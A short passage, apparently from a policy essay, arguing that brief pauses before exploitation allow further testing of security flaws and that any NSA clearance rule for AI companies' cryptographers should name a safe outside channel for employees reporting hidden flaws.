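Officials who want five independent opinions may still be collecting them when attackers start using a flaw. A short pause, like the one that was possible with Fable 5, would leave time for a second test.

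Secrecy conflicts with nearly every safeguard that depends on outsiders. If AI companies' cryptographers needed security clearances, as the NSA has proposed, an employee who thought the agency was keeping a dangerous flaw secret might break the law by telling California's attorney general. Any such rule should name someone outside the NSA, with the right clearance, to whom that employee can safely report.
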